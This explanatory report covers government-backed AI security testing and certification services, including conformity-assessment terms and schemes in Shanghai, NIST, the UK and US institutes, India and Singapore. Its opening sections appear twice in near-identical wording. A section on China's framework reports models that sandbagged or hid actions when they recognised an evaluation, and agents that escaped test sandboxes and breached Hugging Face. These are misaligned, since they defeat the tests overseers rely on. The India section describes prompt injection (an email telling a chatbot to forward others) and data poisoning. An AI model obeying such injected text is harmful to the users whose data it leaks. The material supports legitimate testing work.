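# Public AI security testing and certification services and the expert databases that staff them

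## What is a public AI security testing and certification service?

A public AI security testing and certification service is a facility, run or backed by a government, that tests AI systems for the companies that build or deploy them. In some schemes, the tests can lead to a certificate. For example, a small company in Shanghai that must show the authorities its chatbot is safe can bring it to a platform that the city's information security testing centre opened in September 2026 with small firms in mind. The company gets a verdict and advice on what to fix, according to 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026), a notice from the city's economy and information commission. The platform has many possible customers, since the city had 211 registered generative AI services by August 2026, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to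 211* (2026).

The company now has a test result, but not yet a formal statement that the chatbot meets the rules. A sceptical customer may also wonder who vouches for the tester. The terms for dealing with both problems come from the certification of manufactured goods.

### Testing, certification and accreditation

The umbrella term for testing and certification is conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements. This definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), the reference text of the two main international standards organisations. A product, process, claim, person or organisation can be assessed, and any of them can fail. The requirement must be written down beforehand, and "the chatbot is safe" is too vague to use as one. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration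 of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the Chinese national standard for generative AI services (GB/T 45654), has a usable requirement that at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers be free of 31 listed risks.

ISO/IEC defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by following a set procedure. For example, a laboratory might give a chatbot a thousand prompts and count the bad answers. Its main task is to produce that count, though it may also give an opinion on whether the result is good enough.

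Inspection is an examination to determine whether something meets a set of requirements. Inspectors can check detailed requirements directly, but they need professional judgement to apply general ones. GB/T 45654 contains both kinds. It requires that users be able to stop the provider from training on their input within four clicks of the main screen, which anyone can check. It also requires services that give medical information to have protections appropriate to the risk, which an inspector has to judge.

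In an audit, the auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively to establish how far the requirements are met. Audits often focus more on how an organisation works than on its product. For example, an auditor might read the chatbot company's records to see whether staff repeated their safety assessment after the last major update.

According to ISO/IEC, certification requires three more steps after the findings: a review of whether the tests were suitable and sufficient, a decision on whether they show that the chatbot meets the requirements, and a statement that it does. The statement is a certification if a third party issues it, and a declaration if the company issues it about its own product. Either way, it covers only its stated scope, and it provides assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee.

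Newcomers often confuse accreditation with certification. Both are formal third-party statements, but accreditation is about the assessor. An accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in particular activities. A laboratory's accreditation is therefore evidence about the laboratory, not about any particular chatbot.

A laboratory tests, a certification body decides whether to certify, and an accreditation body checks both. Each role has its own international standard. *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, a page from the French accreditation body Cofrac, lists the standards for the first five roles in the table below, and Dougherty's *Standards and Conformity Assessment* gives the one for accreditation bodies.

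| Role | Standard | Job in the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Puts prompts to the chatbot and counts the failures |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examines the chatbot and judges it against the rules |
| Product certification body | ISO/IEC 17065 | Decides whether the chatbot conforms and issues the certificate |
| Management-system certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Audits and certifies the way the company runs its work |
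| Body certifying persons | ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifies that an individual, such as a tester, is competent |
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Checks the bodies in the other rows |

These standards apply to assessors, so a chatbot cannot "pass" ISO/IEC 17025. The requirements for the chatbot have to come from a law, a contract or a technical standard such as GB/T 45654. ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains that ISO itself does not certify anyone.

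Most of the standards in the table are also general by design. Laboratories still work under ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), which predates today's chatbots and applies to all laboratories, whatever their size. A government can therefore add AI to an existing system instead of creating a new one, but it is unclear how well the old methods work for AI. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, China's state institute for information and communications research, lists harder testing as one of the ways AI differs from traditional network and data security.

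Accreditation bodies check one another through peer assessment, in which representatives of other members of an agreement group examine a body against the group's requirements. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which coordinated accreditors of certification bodies, closed on 1 January 2026. *Resources for Conformity Assessment*, a page on IAF's archived site, directs readers to its successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. The laboratory accreditors' association has also become part of the new organisation, which has given inspection bodies three years to move to the March 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a notice from the British accreditation body, UKAS. Inspection accreditations under the old and new editions will therefore coexist for a while.

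### First, second and third parties

The same chatbot test can be much more or less credible depending on who ran it, and ISO/IEC classify assessments on that basis. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the organisation that provides the object assesses it. The assessment is still first-party if a chatbot company hires an outside consultant but keeps control of the work. A second party has a user's interest in the object, like a bank that tries out the chatbot before buying it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

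Public bodies can be second or third parties under this scheme. ISO/IEC give regulators that protect consumers as an example of a second party, since they represent the interests of users. A certification body is by definition a third party, and a note in an older text of the management-system standard, which the American electronic components association ECIA reproduces, allows such a body to be governmental, with or without regulatory authority. A government testing centre that is neither the developer nor the customer is therefore not automatically a third party. A centre that only tests fits the description of a third party well, but a ministry that tests chatbots because it wants to buy one is a second party.

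Independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, is different from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory that no other organisation owns, but that depends on repeat orders from one AI developer, is independent of that developer and may still find it hard to be impartial.

### Measuring a system and checking a claim

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which produces new evidence about a system, from verification, which checks a claim that somebody has already made. Its evaluation category includes tests of capability and safety, red-teaming (in which people play the attacker) and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Its verification category includes conformity assessment, certification, audit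 and attestation.

These labels differ from ISO/IEC's, but the distinction is still useful. In ISO/IEC terminology, testing is part of conformity assessment, and "verification" means only confirming claims about things that have already happened. Suppose the chatbot company states that 97 percent of its answers are clean. A laboratory that writes and runs its own prompts produces new evidence, while an auditor who recalculates the 97 percent from the company's logs checks the claim. The audit is probably cheaper and doesn't require access to the model, but it relies on the company's choice of questions. If those were easy, the figure can be correct but uninformative.

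Public bodies in AI have mostly taken up the first kind of work without the authority to follow it through. Schwab and colleagues covered nineteen countries and territories plus the European Union, none with its own frontier AI developer, and found that almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Such a body can report a worrying result, but someone else has to decide whether the model stays on sale.

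### What "security" covers

AI security testing means running planned tests on an AI system to find harmful outputs, weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and flaws in its code. For the chatbot, harmful output might be a defamatory answer or dangerous medical advice. An attacker might use a prompt that makes it reveal private data, or a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger planted in the model to change its behaviour. The code around the model matters more once the chatbot can act, because it then connects to other programs, and a flaw in a connection can do damage even when its answers are harmless. The Shanghai platform therefore audits the code of the tools that AI agents use as well as the model's answers.

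English speakers would normally divide this list into safety and security. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for British government departments, defines safety as the ability not to harm life, property or the environment, and security as protection against unauthorised access, misuse and attack. These two categories do not quite cover the list, because the framework treats offensive output as an ethical risk.

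Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mostly chose "safety" in its translation of the standard GB/T 45654 because, according to the translators' note, the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems. The Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title. The standard belongs to China's national committee on cybersecurity, which may reinforce that usage. A British reader would consider few of its 31 risks to be cybersecurity risks. They include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets, and unreliable answers in medicine and finance.

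This matters beyond translation because the standard's reference methods treat the two halves of *anquan* differently. For content, the assessor puts questions to the model and counts the results. For backdoors and flaws in code, the assessor reads the provider's records to check that the provider has looked for them and dealt with what it found. In the previous section's terms, the content half is measurement and much of the attack half is checking claims. Someone who hears that a Chinese chatbot has passed its "security assessment" may wrongly picture a team of hackers trying to break in.

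### Why the service needs experts

Much of this work runs without people. The Shanghai platform grades answers automatically, and a script can count clicks. Experts are needed where the rules leave something open, starting with the design of the test. In its summary of a 2024 report on AI security testing by the European standards body ETSI, the University of Cyprus research centre KIOS lists three things testers need: a way to generate test cases, a rule for deciding whether each outcome is a pass or a fail, and a criterion for when they have tested enough. A computer can apply all three, but people have to choose them. There is no complete list of possible attacks on a chatbot, so deciding when to stop testing is partly a decision about which risks matter.

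General requirements most clearly call for judgement. Under GB/T 45654, an assessor must decide, without a numerical threshold, whether a provider has mixed domestic and foreign training data in a "reasonable" proportion and whether an interview shows that the person in charge of intellectual property understands the job.

Grading is split more between people and software. GB/T 45654 provides for each to grade the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and the model has to reach 90 percent on both. The human check might be useful because automatic graders make mistakes. The Shanghai centre puts its automatic grader's accuracy at 95 percent or better, so it could misjudge up to fifty answers in a thousand. The pass mark allows a hundred bad answers, so if every error were lenient, a chatbot with 150 bad answers would pass. Errors will rarely all be lenient, and human graders make mistakes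 too, so I think this is a better argument for sending people the doubtful answers than for having them grade everything.

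## What is a public AI security testing and certification service?

A public AI security testing and certification service is a facility, run or backed by a government, that tests AI systems for the companies that build or deploy them. In some schemes, the testing can lead to a certificate. 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026), a notice from Shanghai's economy and information commission, describes a platform that the city's information security testing centre opened in September 2026 with small firms in mind. A small company that must show the authorities its chatbot is safe can have it tested there and get back a verdict and advice on what to fix. The platform has many possible customers, since Shanghai had 211 registered generative AI services by August 2026, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

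The company now has a test result but does not yet have a formal statement that the chatbot meets the rules. A sceptical customer may also wonder who vouches for the tester. The terms for dealing with both problems predate AI and come from the certification of manufactured goods.

### Testing, certification and accreditation

Testing and certification are both forms of conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements. The definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), the reference text of the two main international standards organisations. An assessment can cover a product, process, claim, person or organisation, and it can end in failure. The requirement must be written down beforehand, and "the chatbot is safe" is too vague. The Chinese national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration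 for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025, GB/T 45654), has a usable requirement that at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers be free of 31 listed risks.

Testing, as ISO/IEC defines it, means determining one or more characteristics of an object by following a set procedure. For example, a laboratory might give a chatbot a thousand prompts and count the bad answers. It may also give an opinion on whether the result is good enough, but its main task is to produce the count.

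Inspection is an examination that determines whether something conforms to requirements. Inspectors can check detailed requirements directly but need professional judgement for general ones. GB/T 45654 contains both kinds. For example, users must be able to stop the provider from training on their input within four clicks of the main screen, which anyone can check. A service that gives medical information must have protections appropriate to the risk, and deciding whether they are appropriate requires judgement.

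In an audit, the auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively to establish how far the object meets the requirements. Audits often focus more on how an organisation works than on its product. For example, an auditor might read the chatbot company's records to check whether staff repeated their safety assessment after the last major update.

This work is not yet certification, because ISO/IEC place three further steps after the findings. Someone reviews whether the tests were suitable and sufficient, someone decides whether they show that the chatbot meets the requirements, and someone issues a statement that it does. The statement is a certification if a third party issues it, and a declaration if the company issues it about its own product. Either way, it covers only its stated scope and gives assurance, but is not in itself a legal guarantee.

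Accreditation differs from certification in that it applies to the organizations that do the testing and certifying. An accreditation body, acting as a third party, formally attests that a laboratory or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in particular activities. A laboratory's accreditation is therefore not evidence about any particular chatbot.

A laboratory tests, a certification body decides whether to certify, and an accreditation body checks both. Each role has its own international standard. The French accreditation body Cofrac lists the standards for the first five roles in the table below on its page *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, and Dougherty's *Standards and Conformity Assessment* gives the one for accreditation bodies.

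| Role | Standard | Job in the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Puts prompts to the chatbot and counts the failures |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examines the chatbot and judges it against the rules |
| Product certification body | ISO/IEC 17065 | Decides whether the chatbot conforms and issues the certificate |
| Management-system certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Audits and certifies the way the company runs its work |
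| Body certifying persons | ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifies that an individual, such as a tester, is competent |
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Checks the bodies in the other rows |

These standards set requirements for assessors, so a chatbot cannot pass ISO/IEC 17025. The requirements for the chatbot have to come from a law, a contract or a technical standard such as GB/T 45654. ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains that ISO does not certify anyone.

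The standards in the table are also general by design. Laboratories still work under ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), which predates today's chatbots and applies to laboratories of any size. This lets a government add AI to an existing system, but it leaves open how well the old methods work for AI. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, China's state institute for information and communications research, lists harder testing among the ways AI security differs from traditional network and data security.

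Accreditation bodies check one another through peer assessment, in which representatives of other members of an agreement group examine a body against the group's requirements. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which coordinated accreditors of certification bodies, closed on 1 January 2026. *Resources for Conformity Assessment*, a page on its archived site, now directs readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a name the laboratory accreditors' association has also taken. Under that association's transition plan, inspection bodies have three years to move to the edition of ISO/IEC 17020 published in March 2026, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a notice from the British accreditation body UKAS. Accreditations to the older and newer editions will therefore coexist for a while.

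### First, second and third parties

The weight given to a chatbot test can depend on who ran it, and ISO/IEC classify assessments on that basis. A first-party assessment, or self-assessment, is done by the organisation that provides the object being assessed. If the chatbot company hires an outside consultant but keeps control of the work, the assessment is still first-party. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user interest in the object, such as a bank testing the chatbot before buying it. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

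Public bodies can be second or third parties under this scheme. ISO/IEC give regulators that protect consumers as an example of a second party, since they represent the interests of users. A certification body, however, is by definition a third party, and it can be governmental, with or without regulatory authority, according to a note in an older text of the management-system standard reproduced by the American electronic components association ECIA. A government testing centre is therefore not automatically a third party just because it is neither the developer nor the customer. A centre that only tests fits the description of a third party well, while a ministry that tests chatbots because it wants to buy one is a second party.

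Independence is freedom from another organisation's control, which is different from impartiality, or objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory that has no outside owner but depends on repeat orders from one AI developer is independent of that developer, but may still find it hard to be impartial.

### Measuring a system and checking a claim

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which produces new evidence about a system, from verification, which checks a claim that somebody has already made. Its evaluation methods include capability and safety tests, red-teaming (in which people play the attacker) and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Its verification methods include conformity assessment, certification, audit and attestation.

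The labels differ from those of ISO/IEC, which treats testing as part of conformity assessment and uses "verification" more narrowly, typically for confirming claims about things that have already happened. The distinction is still useful. Suppose the chatbot company states that 97 percent of its answers are clean. A laboratory that writes and runs its own prompts produces new evidence, while an auditor who recalculates the 97 percent from the company's logs checks the claim. The audit probably costs less and needs no access to the model, but it relies on the company's choice of questions. If those were easy, the figure can be correct but uninformative.

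Public bodies that test AI often lack the authority to act on the results. Schwab and colleagues found this was true of almost every evaluation body in the nineteen countries and territories they studied, plus the European Union, all without a frontier AI developer of their own. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample imposed a binding evaluation requirement on model developers. A body without authority to act can report a worrying result, but someone else has to decide whether the model stays on sale.

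### What "security" covers

AI security testing means running planned tests on an AI system to find harmful outputs, weaknesses that attackers could exploit and flaws in its code. For the chatbot, harmful output might be a defamatory answer or dangerous medical advice. An attacker might use a prompt that makes it reveal private data, or a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger in the model that changes its behaviour. The code around the model matters more once the chatbot can take actions, because it then connects to other programs, and a flaw in a connection can do damage even when the chatbot's answers are harmless. The Shanghai platform therefore audits both the model's answers and the code of the tools that AI agents use.

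English usage would normally split this list between safety and security. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for British government departments, defines safety as the ability not to harm life, property or the environment, and security as protection against unauthorised access, misuse and attack. The framework treats offensive output as an ethical risk, so these two categories do not quite cover the list.

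Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". The translators of GB/T 45654 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say they mostly chose "safety" because the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems. The Chinese drafters' English title uses "security". Institutions may reinforce the habit of treating the two together. The standard belongs to China's national committee on cybersecurity, and its 31 risks include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets, and unreliable answers in medicine and finance. A British reader would consider few of these risks part of cybersecurity.

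The translation matters because the standard's reference methods treat the two halves of *anquan* differently. For content, the assessor puts questions to the model and tallies the results. For backdoors and flaws in code, the assessor reads the provider's records to check that it has looked for them and dealt with what it found. Much of the assessment of protection against attack therefore relies on the provider's claims, and a Chinese chatbot that has passed its "security assessment" may not have faced a team of hackers trying to break in.

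### Why the service needs experts

Much of this work is automated. Software grades the answers on the Shanghai platform, and a script can count clicks. Experts are needed where the rules leave something open, starting with the design of the test. KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, summarises a 2024 report on AI security testing from the European standards body ETSI. According to that summary, testers need a way to generate test cases, a rule for deciding whether each outcome is a pass or a fail, and a criterion for when they have tested enough. A computer can apply these, but someone has to choose them first. Because the list of possible attacks on a chatbot is open-ended, deciding when to stop testing is partly a decision about which risks matter.

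Assessors most clearly need judgement when requirements are general. Under GB/T 45654, they have to decide, without a numerical threshold, whether a provider has mixed domestic and foreign training data in a "reasonable" proportion, and whether an interview shows that the person in charge of intellectual property understands the job.

Grading is more mixed between people and software. GB/T 45654 provides for each to grade the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and the model has to reach 90 percent both times. The human check may be useful because software makes mistakes. The Shanghai centre puts its automatic grader's accuracy at 95 percent or better, so it could misjudge up to 50 answers in 1,000. The pass mark allows 100 bad answers, so if every error were lenient, a chatbot with 150 bad answers would pass. Errors will rarely all be lenient, and human graders make mistakes too, so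 this is a better argument for having people grade the doubtful answers than for having them grade everything.

The British framework leaves the choice of whether to go ahead to senior owners and governance boards, and suggests an ethics panel for some of the evidence. The main reason for having people decide is that a company that fails certification, or a user harmed by a certified chatbot, needs someone who is responsible for the decision and can defend it. A language model could still give an opinion on whether a safeguard is adequate, and standard-setters evidently expect certifiers to use AI. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* reports that the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17024 contains requirements for doing so. One centre would struggle to employ specialists in medicine, child protection, media law and software attacks, so some services keep an expert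 database, a register of vetted specialists whom they call on case by case.

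## Which public testing services exist, and how are they organised?

Public testing services differ mainly in who does the testing. In Shanghai, a state centre runs the tests on its own platform. The American standards agency NIST hosts a neutral testbed, where outsiders supply the test data and the models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test the most advanced models by agreement with their developers, and India has a public laboratory that sells audits. Singapore publishes free testing tools and leaves the testing of companies' products to private firms. Who does the testing affects what a company pays, which risks it learns about and how useful its result is to others.

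### Shanghai's shared platform

Shanghai's information security testing centre launched 智测能手 (roughly, "skilled hand at smart testing"), a platform for testing the safety of generative AI, on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the city's cybersecurity week. The city's internet regulator and its economy and information commission guided the work. The centre presents it as the first public platform of its kind in China, according to 上海经信委. Other Chinese organisations were already doing such tests, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had described a growing number of them.

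Only one of the platform's four modules tests a model's behaviour. It runs automated tests for illegal content, discrimination and factual errors. A chatbot company would probably start with this module, since these risks overlap with those in the national standard GB/T 45654. In its description, the centre doesn't mention testing whether an attacker can use prompts to bypass the model's safeguards.

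Another module checks the labels that Chinese rules require on AI-generated content. Providers must add both explicit labels that people can see or hear and implicit labels hidden in the file's data. A company can upload text, images, audio or video, either as a single file or in a batch. The module checks both kinds of label against the rules and the national standard GB 45438-2025, and the company can then download a report.

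The detection module uses several algorithms to assess whether AI produced a text, recording, image or video of unknown origin. It also checks for swapped faces, cloned voices and manipulated body movements. The module is probably more useful to a website that receives other people's videos than to a chatbot developer. The centre gives an accuracy figure for its grading of model answers but not for its detector, so a website can't tell from the announcement how often the detector would flag a genuine video.

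In the code audit module, a lead AI agent divides the work among several others, which scan different parts of the code in parallel. A checking agent then removes false alarms from their findings, and the system also tests suspected flaws in a sandbox, an isolated environment where running the code can do no harm. For each remaining flaw, the report explains how an attacker could reach it and how much they could control, and includes a working demonstration of the attack. The module covers more than 20 programming languages and the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the most serious web application security risks. It also audits code that connects AI agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, and the packaged "skills" that give agents new abilities. Much of this design is meant to reduce false alarms, which waste a small company's time. It does less about flaws that the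 scanning agents miss, because the checking agent only reviews what they report.

AI companies from anywhere in China can use the platform, though the centre gives priority to the compliance needs of small and medium-sized ones. The centre describes the service as *puhui* (普惠), which suggests wide access at low cost, but it has not announced a price. It also has not announced a certificate or any legal privilege for companies that pass. For now, the main benefit is that companies can find and fix problems before they have to deal with the regulator.

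Shanghai's generative AI services would be hard to test by hand. By 11 November 2026, 213 had completed a procedure called filing, according to 财联社's *上海：新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Another 264 had completed a separate procedure, registration, by 9 November, according to 界面's *上海市新增5款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Under an undated Shanghai procurement document, a contractor supporting the city's internet regulator would have to carry out at least 28 safety assessments, covering news services and other apps as well as generative AI, and provide at least 12 person-months of on-site work. Even if all the assessments were of generative AI services, they would cover only a small share of those on the two lists.

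### Testing capacity in China's national framework

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on the day the Shanghai platform opened. It follows versions from 2024 and 2025, and has a section on improving the country's capacity to govern AI safety. The framework isn't binding, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), described it as a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, which gives companies a reason to follow it.

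*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央视新闻, 2026) reports that the framework calls for more capacity to test safety and to recognise and trace AI-generated content. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the assessments, and regulators review them and make spot checks. Li also wants the content and scope of tests to change as the technology does, with staged assessments and emergency tests throughout a system's life. A platform like Shanghai's could serve the first two layers, because a company might use it to prepare its own assessment or to get an outside opinion on one.

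Wang Zhiwei, of the internet regulator's data and technology centre, told CCTV News (央视新闻) that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safeguards. These needs roughly match the Shanghai platform's weaker areas. Its code audit may catch some flawed components, but the announcement of the platform includes no test for contaminated training data.

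More tests won't help much if models behave differently during them. TC260 warns that some models have recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately lowered their performance or concealed what they had done to get a better result. Others have broken out of their isolated test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores. OpenAI disclosed one such case in July 2026, in which its agents escaped a test environment and breached the AI software repository Hugging Face (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). A testing service therefore has to keep the model from recognising the test and also contain it if it misbehaves. Preventing recognition seems harder for a shared platform, because many companies will see what its tests look like.

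China is also still developing the tests themselves. In July 2026, a state research centre for industrial information security invited organisations to help it build a safety benchmark for large models, according to 人民财讯's *大模型安全测评基准共建行动正式启动* (2026). The benchmark will cover content, alignment with values, robustness, fairness, privacy and truthfulness. Partners could bring expertise the centre lacks, but any model developers among them would be helping to design tests that may later be used on their own models.

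### NIST's neutral testbed

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. To keep the test data from developers, NIST holds it in a closed environment and runs their models there. Developers train models on huge amounts of text and images from the internet, so a model may have seen public test questions during training and score well by remembering the answers. The closed environment also lets an organisation use data for testing that it would never publish.

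NIST (2026) separates participants into two tracks. Data providers submit an original dataset that others can't access and a meaningful task to perform on it, and they learn how well leading models do that task. For example, a genetics laboratory could supply unpublished images and find out which model reads them best, without giving the images to any of the developers. Model providers submit models and learn how these compare with others on the same data and measures. NIST does the scoring as a neutral third party.

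Anyone who accepts the programme's agreement and rules can take part, but NIST's capacity limits how many tests and models it can accept. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. In the first phase, NIST will accept very few additional tests and models, mainly to practise working with outside partners. It will accept a small number and widen the range of tasks in the second phase, then accept a large number in the third. The fourth phase is open-ended growth towards hundreds of tests, full automation and enough security to hold sensitive government data. NIST has set no dates for the phases because their timing depends on its capacity and on how many people take part.

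NIST tests models in order of arrival, as capacity allows, but in the early phases it will choose data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much impact it expects from them. This is sensible for a new programme, but the early rankings will partly reflect which tests were convenient to run.

NIST plans to publish the results on a leaderboard that lists each model by name with its scores and their uncertainty. Reporting the uncertainty is useful because small gaps between models can be due to chance. A good score is not official approval, and NIST states that naming a commercial product does not imply recommendation or endorsement. NIST has not announced a fee.

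AITE's first three tasks test how well models that handle both images and language analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. These tasks measure performance, not security, so a high score in genomics is no evidence that a model will refuse a dangerous request or resist an attacker. The design could still suit security testing later, using a secret set of attack prompts. Keeping the prompts secret would help for much the same reason as keeping the images secret, since developers can train a model to refuse known prompts without making it safer against new ones.

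### Government institutes that test by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test for dangerous abilities, but they work mainly with the developers of the most advanced models. The UK institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its purpose as giving governments an evidence-based understanding of how safe such systems are. The institute's staff design and run evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks. It has built up its evaluation team since November 2023 and changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025.

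The American centre is part of NIST, but its work is separate from AITE. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, examining what the models could do in biology, cyber attacks and software development. The Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025 and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

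This arrangement is more like a research partnership than a testing service. The government chooses what to study and pays its own evaluators, while the developer provides access and staff time. In return, the developer gets findings from evaluators who may know things it doesn't, for example about biological weapons, and may be able to fix problems before release. Both institutes started out without the power to block a model, so a bad result has no automatic legal effect. They also depend on developers' goodwill for early access, so they have a reason not to antagonise the companies they test.

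A small firm with a customer-service chatbot is unlikely to get an agreement like this. The British government is trying to develop a private market that could serve such firms. In September 2025 it announced an £11 million fund for research, pilot projects and new methods in AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and giving others grounds to trust them. According to the OECD, the fund covers the eight sectors in Britain's industrial strategy and will work alongside the institute. The money is for developing new ways of testing, so it won't necessarily make ordinary tests cheaper.

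### India's public laboratory

India's Standardisation Testing and Quality Certification Directorate (STQC), part of the electronics and IT ministry, works more like a conventional laboratory. It has added AI to its existing services, which include testing, calibration and certification. STQC offers an *AI/ML Security Audit* that covers AI applications, large language models, their APIs and the infrastructure they run on.

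Most of the audit is about attacks. For a chatbot, the auditors would try prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. If the chatbot summarises customers' emails, one email might contain an instruction to forward all the others. The auditors would also look at data poisoning, where someone tampers with the training data to change how the model behaves, and test whether carefully altered inputs can fool it. A review of access controls and configuration covers more ordinary mistakes, such as giving too many people access to an administrator's account.

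STQC's list includes prompt injection and data poisoning, which the Shanghai platform's announcement doesn't mention. It leaves out false statements and discrimination, which are on the Shanghai list. A company that used only one of these services could get a good result and still have a serious problem of the kind the other covers.

STQC serves both industry and government bodies. Its charges follow approved guidelines, and customers pay through the government's online payment portal (STQC, 2025). The laboratory promises to identify weaknesses and help customers strengthen their systems, but its AI audit comes with no certificate or legal status.

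Companies may soon have more reason to buy an AI security audit. In November 2026 India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued guidelines for these audits that sort systems into four risk tiers. The guidelines make no exceptions for small firms or start-ups whose systems are high-risk or critical, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). CERT-In did not state the guidelines' legal basis, when they apply or what happens to organisations that ignore them. Until it does, a small company can't easily tell whether an audit is legally required or just good practice.

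### Singapore's public tools and private testers

Singapore's government has put most of its effort into helping a private testing industry grow. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, owns the AI Verify Foundation, which publishes testing tools and runs programmes for companies. The AI Verify testing framework dates from 2022 and lets organisations assess their AI systems against 11 principles of AI governance. IMDA later extended it to generative AI. The foundation says its open-source toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests applications built on large language models before and after deployment. A company that uses these tools on its own product is assessing itself, but outsiders can inspect and repeat the tests.

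Companies that want an outside tester can apply to the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It is a matching service, not a technical environment, and the tests take place on the company's systems or the tester's. After the foundation accepts an application, it introduces the company to suitable testers, and the two sides agree on commercial terms. They have three months to finish the tests and write a case study, which the foundation publishes.

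AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) limits the scheme to applications that are live or meant to go live, and excludes the foundation models beneath them. Each application must also add to what the foundation and IMDA already know, for example by involving a new type of risk or a new industry. A start-up with an ordinary customer-service chatbot could therefore fail to qualify.

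The foundation provides guidance and introductions for free. The tester may charge, especially if it has already done one free test through the scheme. In 2025 the foundation was working on partial funding for companies, with a preference for tests done in Singapore. The test results stay between the company and the tester unless one of them asks to share them and the agency or regulator agrees. The published case study describes the methods and difficulties but not the results. This privacy probably makes companies more willing to look for embarrassing problems, but customers can't tell from the case study whether the product did well. Participation does not bring regulatory approval.

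By May 2026, the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total equals the 17 companies in the early 2025 pilot plus the 13 pairs in the latest group, so the scheme seems to have added only about 13 tests in its first ten months. Those tests covered applications as varied as Changi General Hospital's chatbot, which junior doctors use to look up treatment guidelines and drug doses, and the Singapore Academy of Law's tool for answering legal research questions.

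One of the private testers, AIDX Tech, worked on a job-matching feature for the recruitment site Jobstreet and on a chatbot that gives early emotional support to children and young people. As 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ② AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'* reported after visiting its office for South Korea's *Electronic Times*, staff choose a model and version on the company's platform, which then offers tests by area of risk, such as threatening content, cultural bias and personal data. AIDX has about 10,000 test cases and scores each result from 1 to 5, with low scores for dangerous content. Its founder, Yifan Jia, pointed out that a safe model doesn't guarantee that a service built on it is safe. For example, a slightly cold reply might be harmless on a recruitment site but could seriously harm a distressed child, even if both services used the same model.

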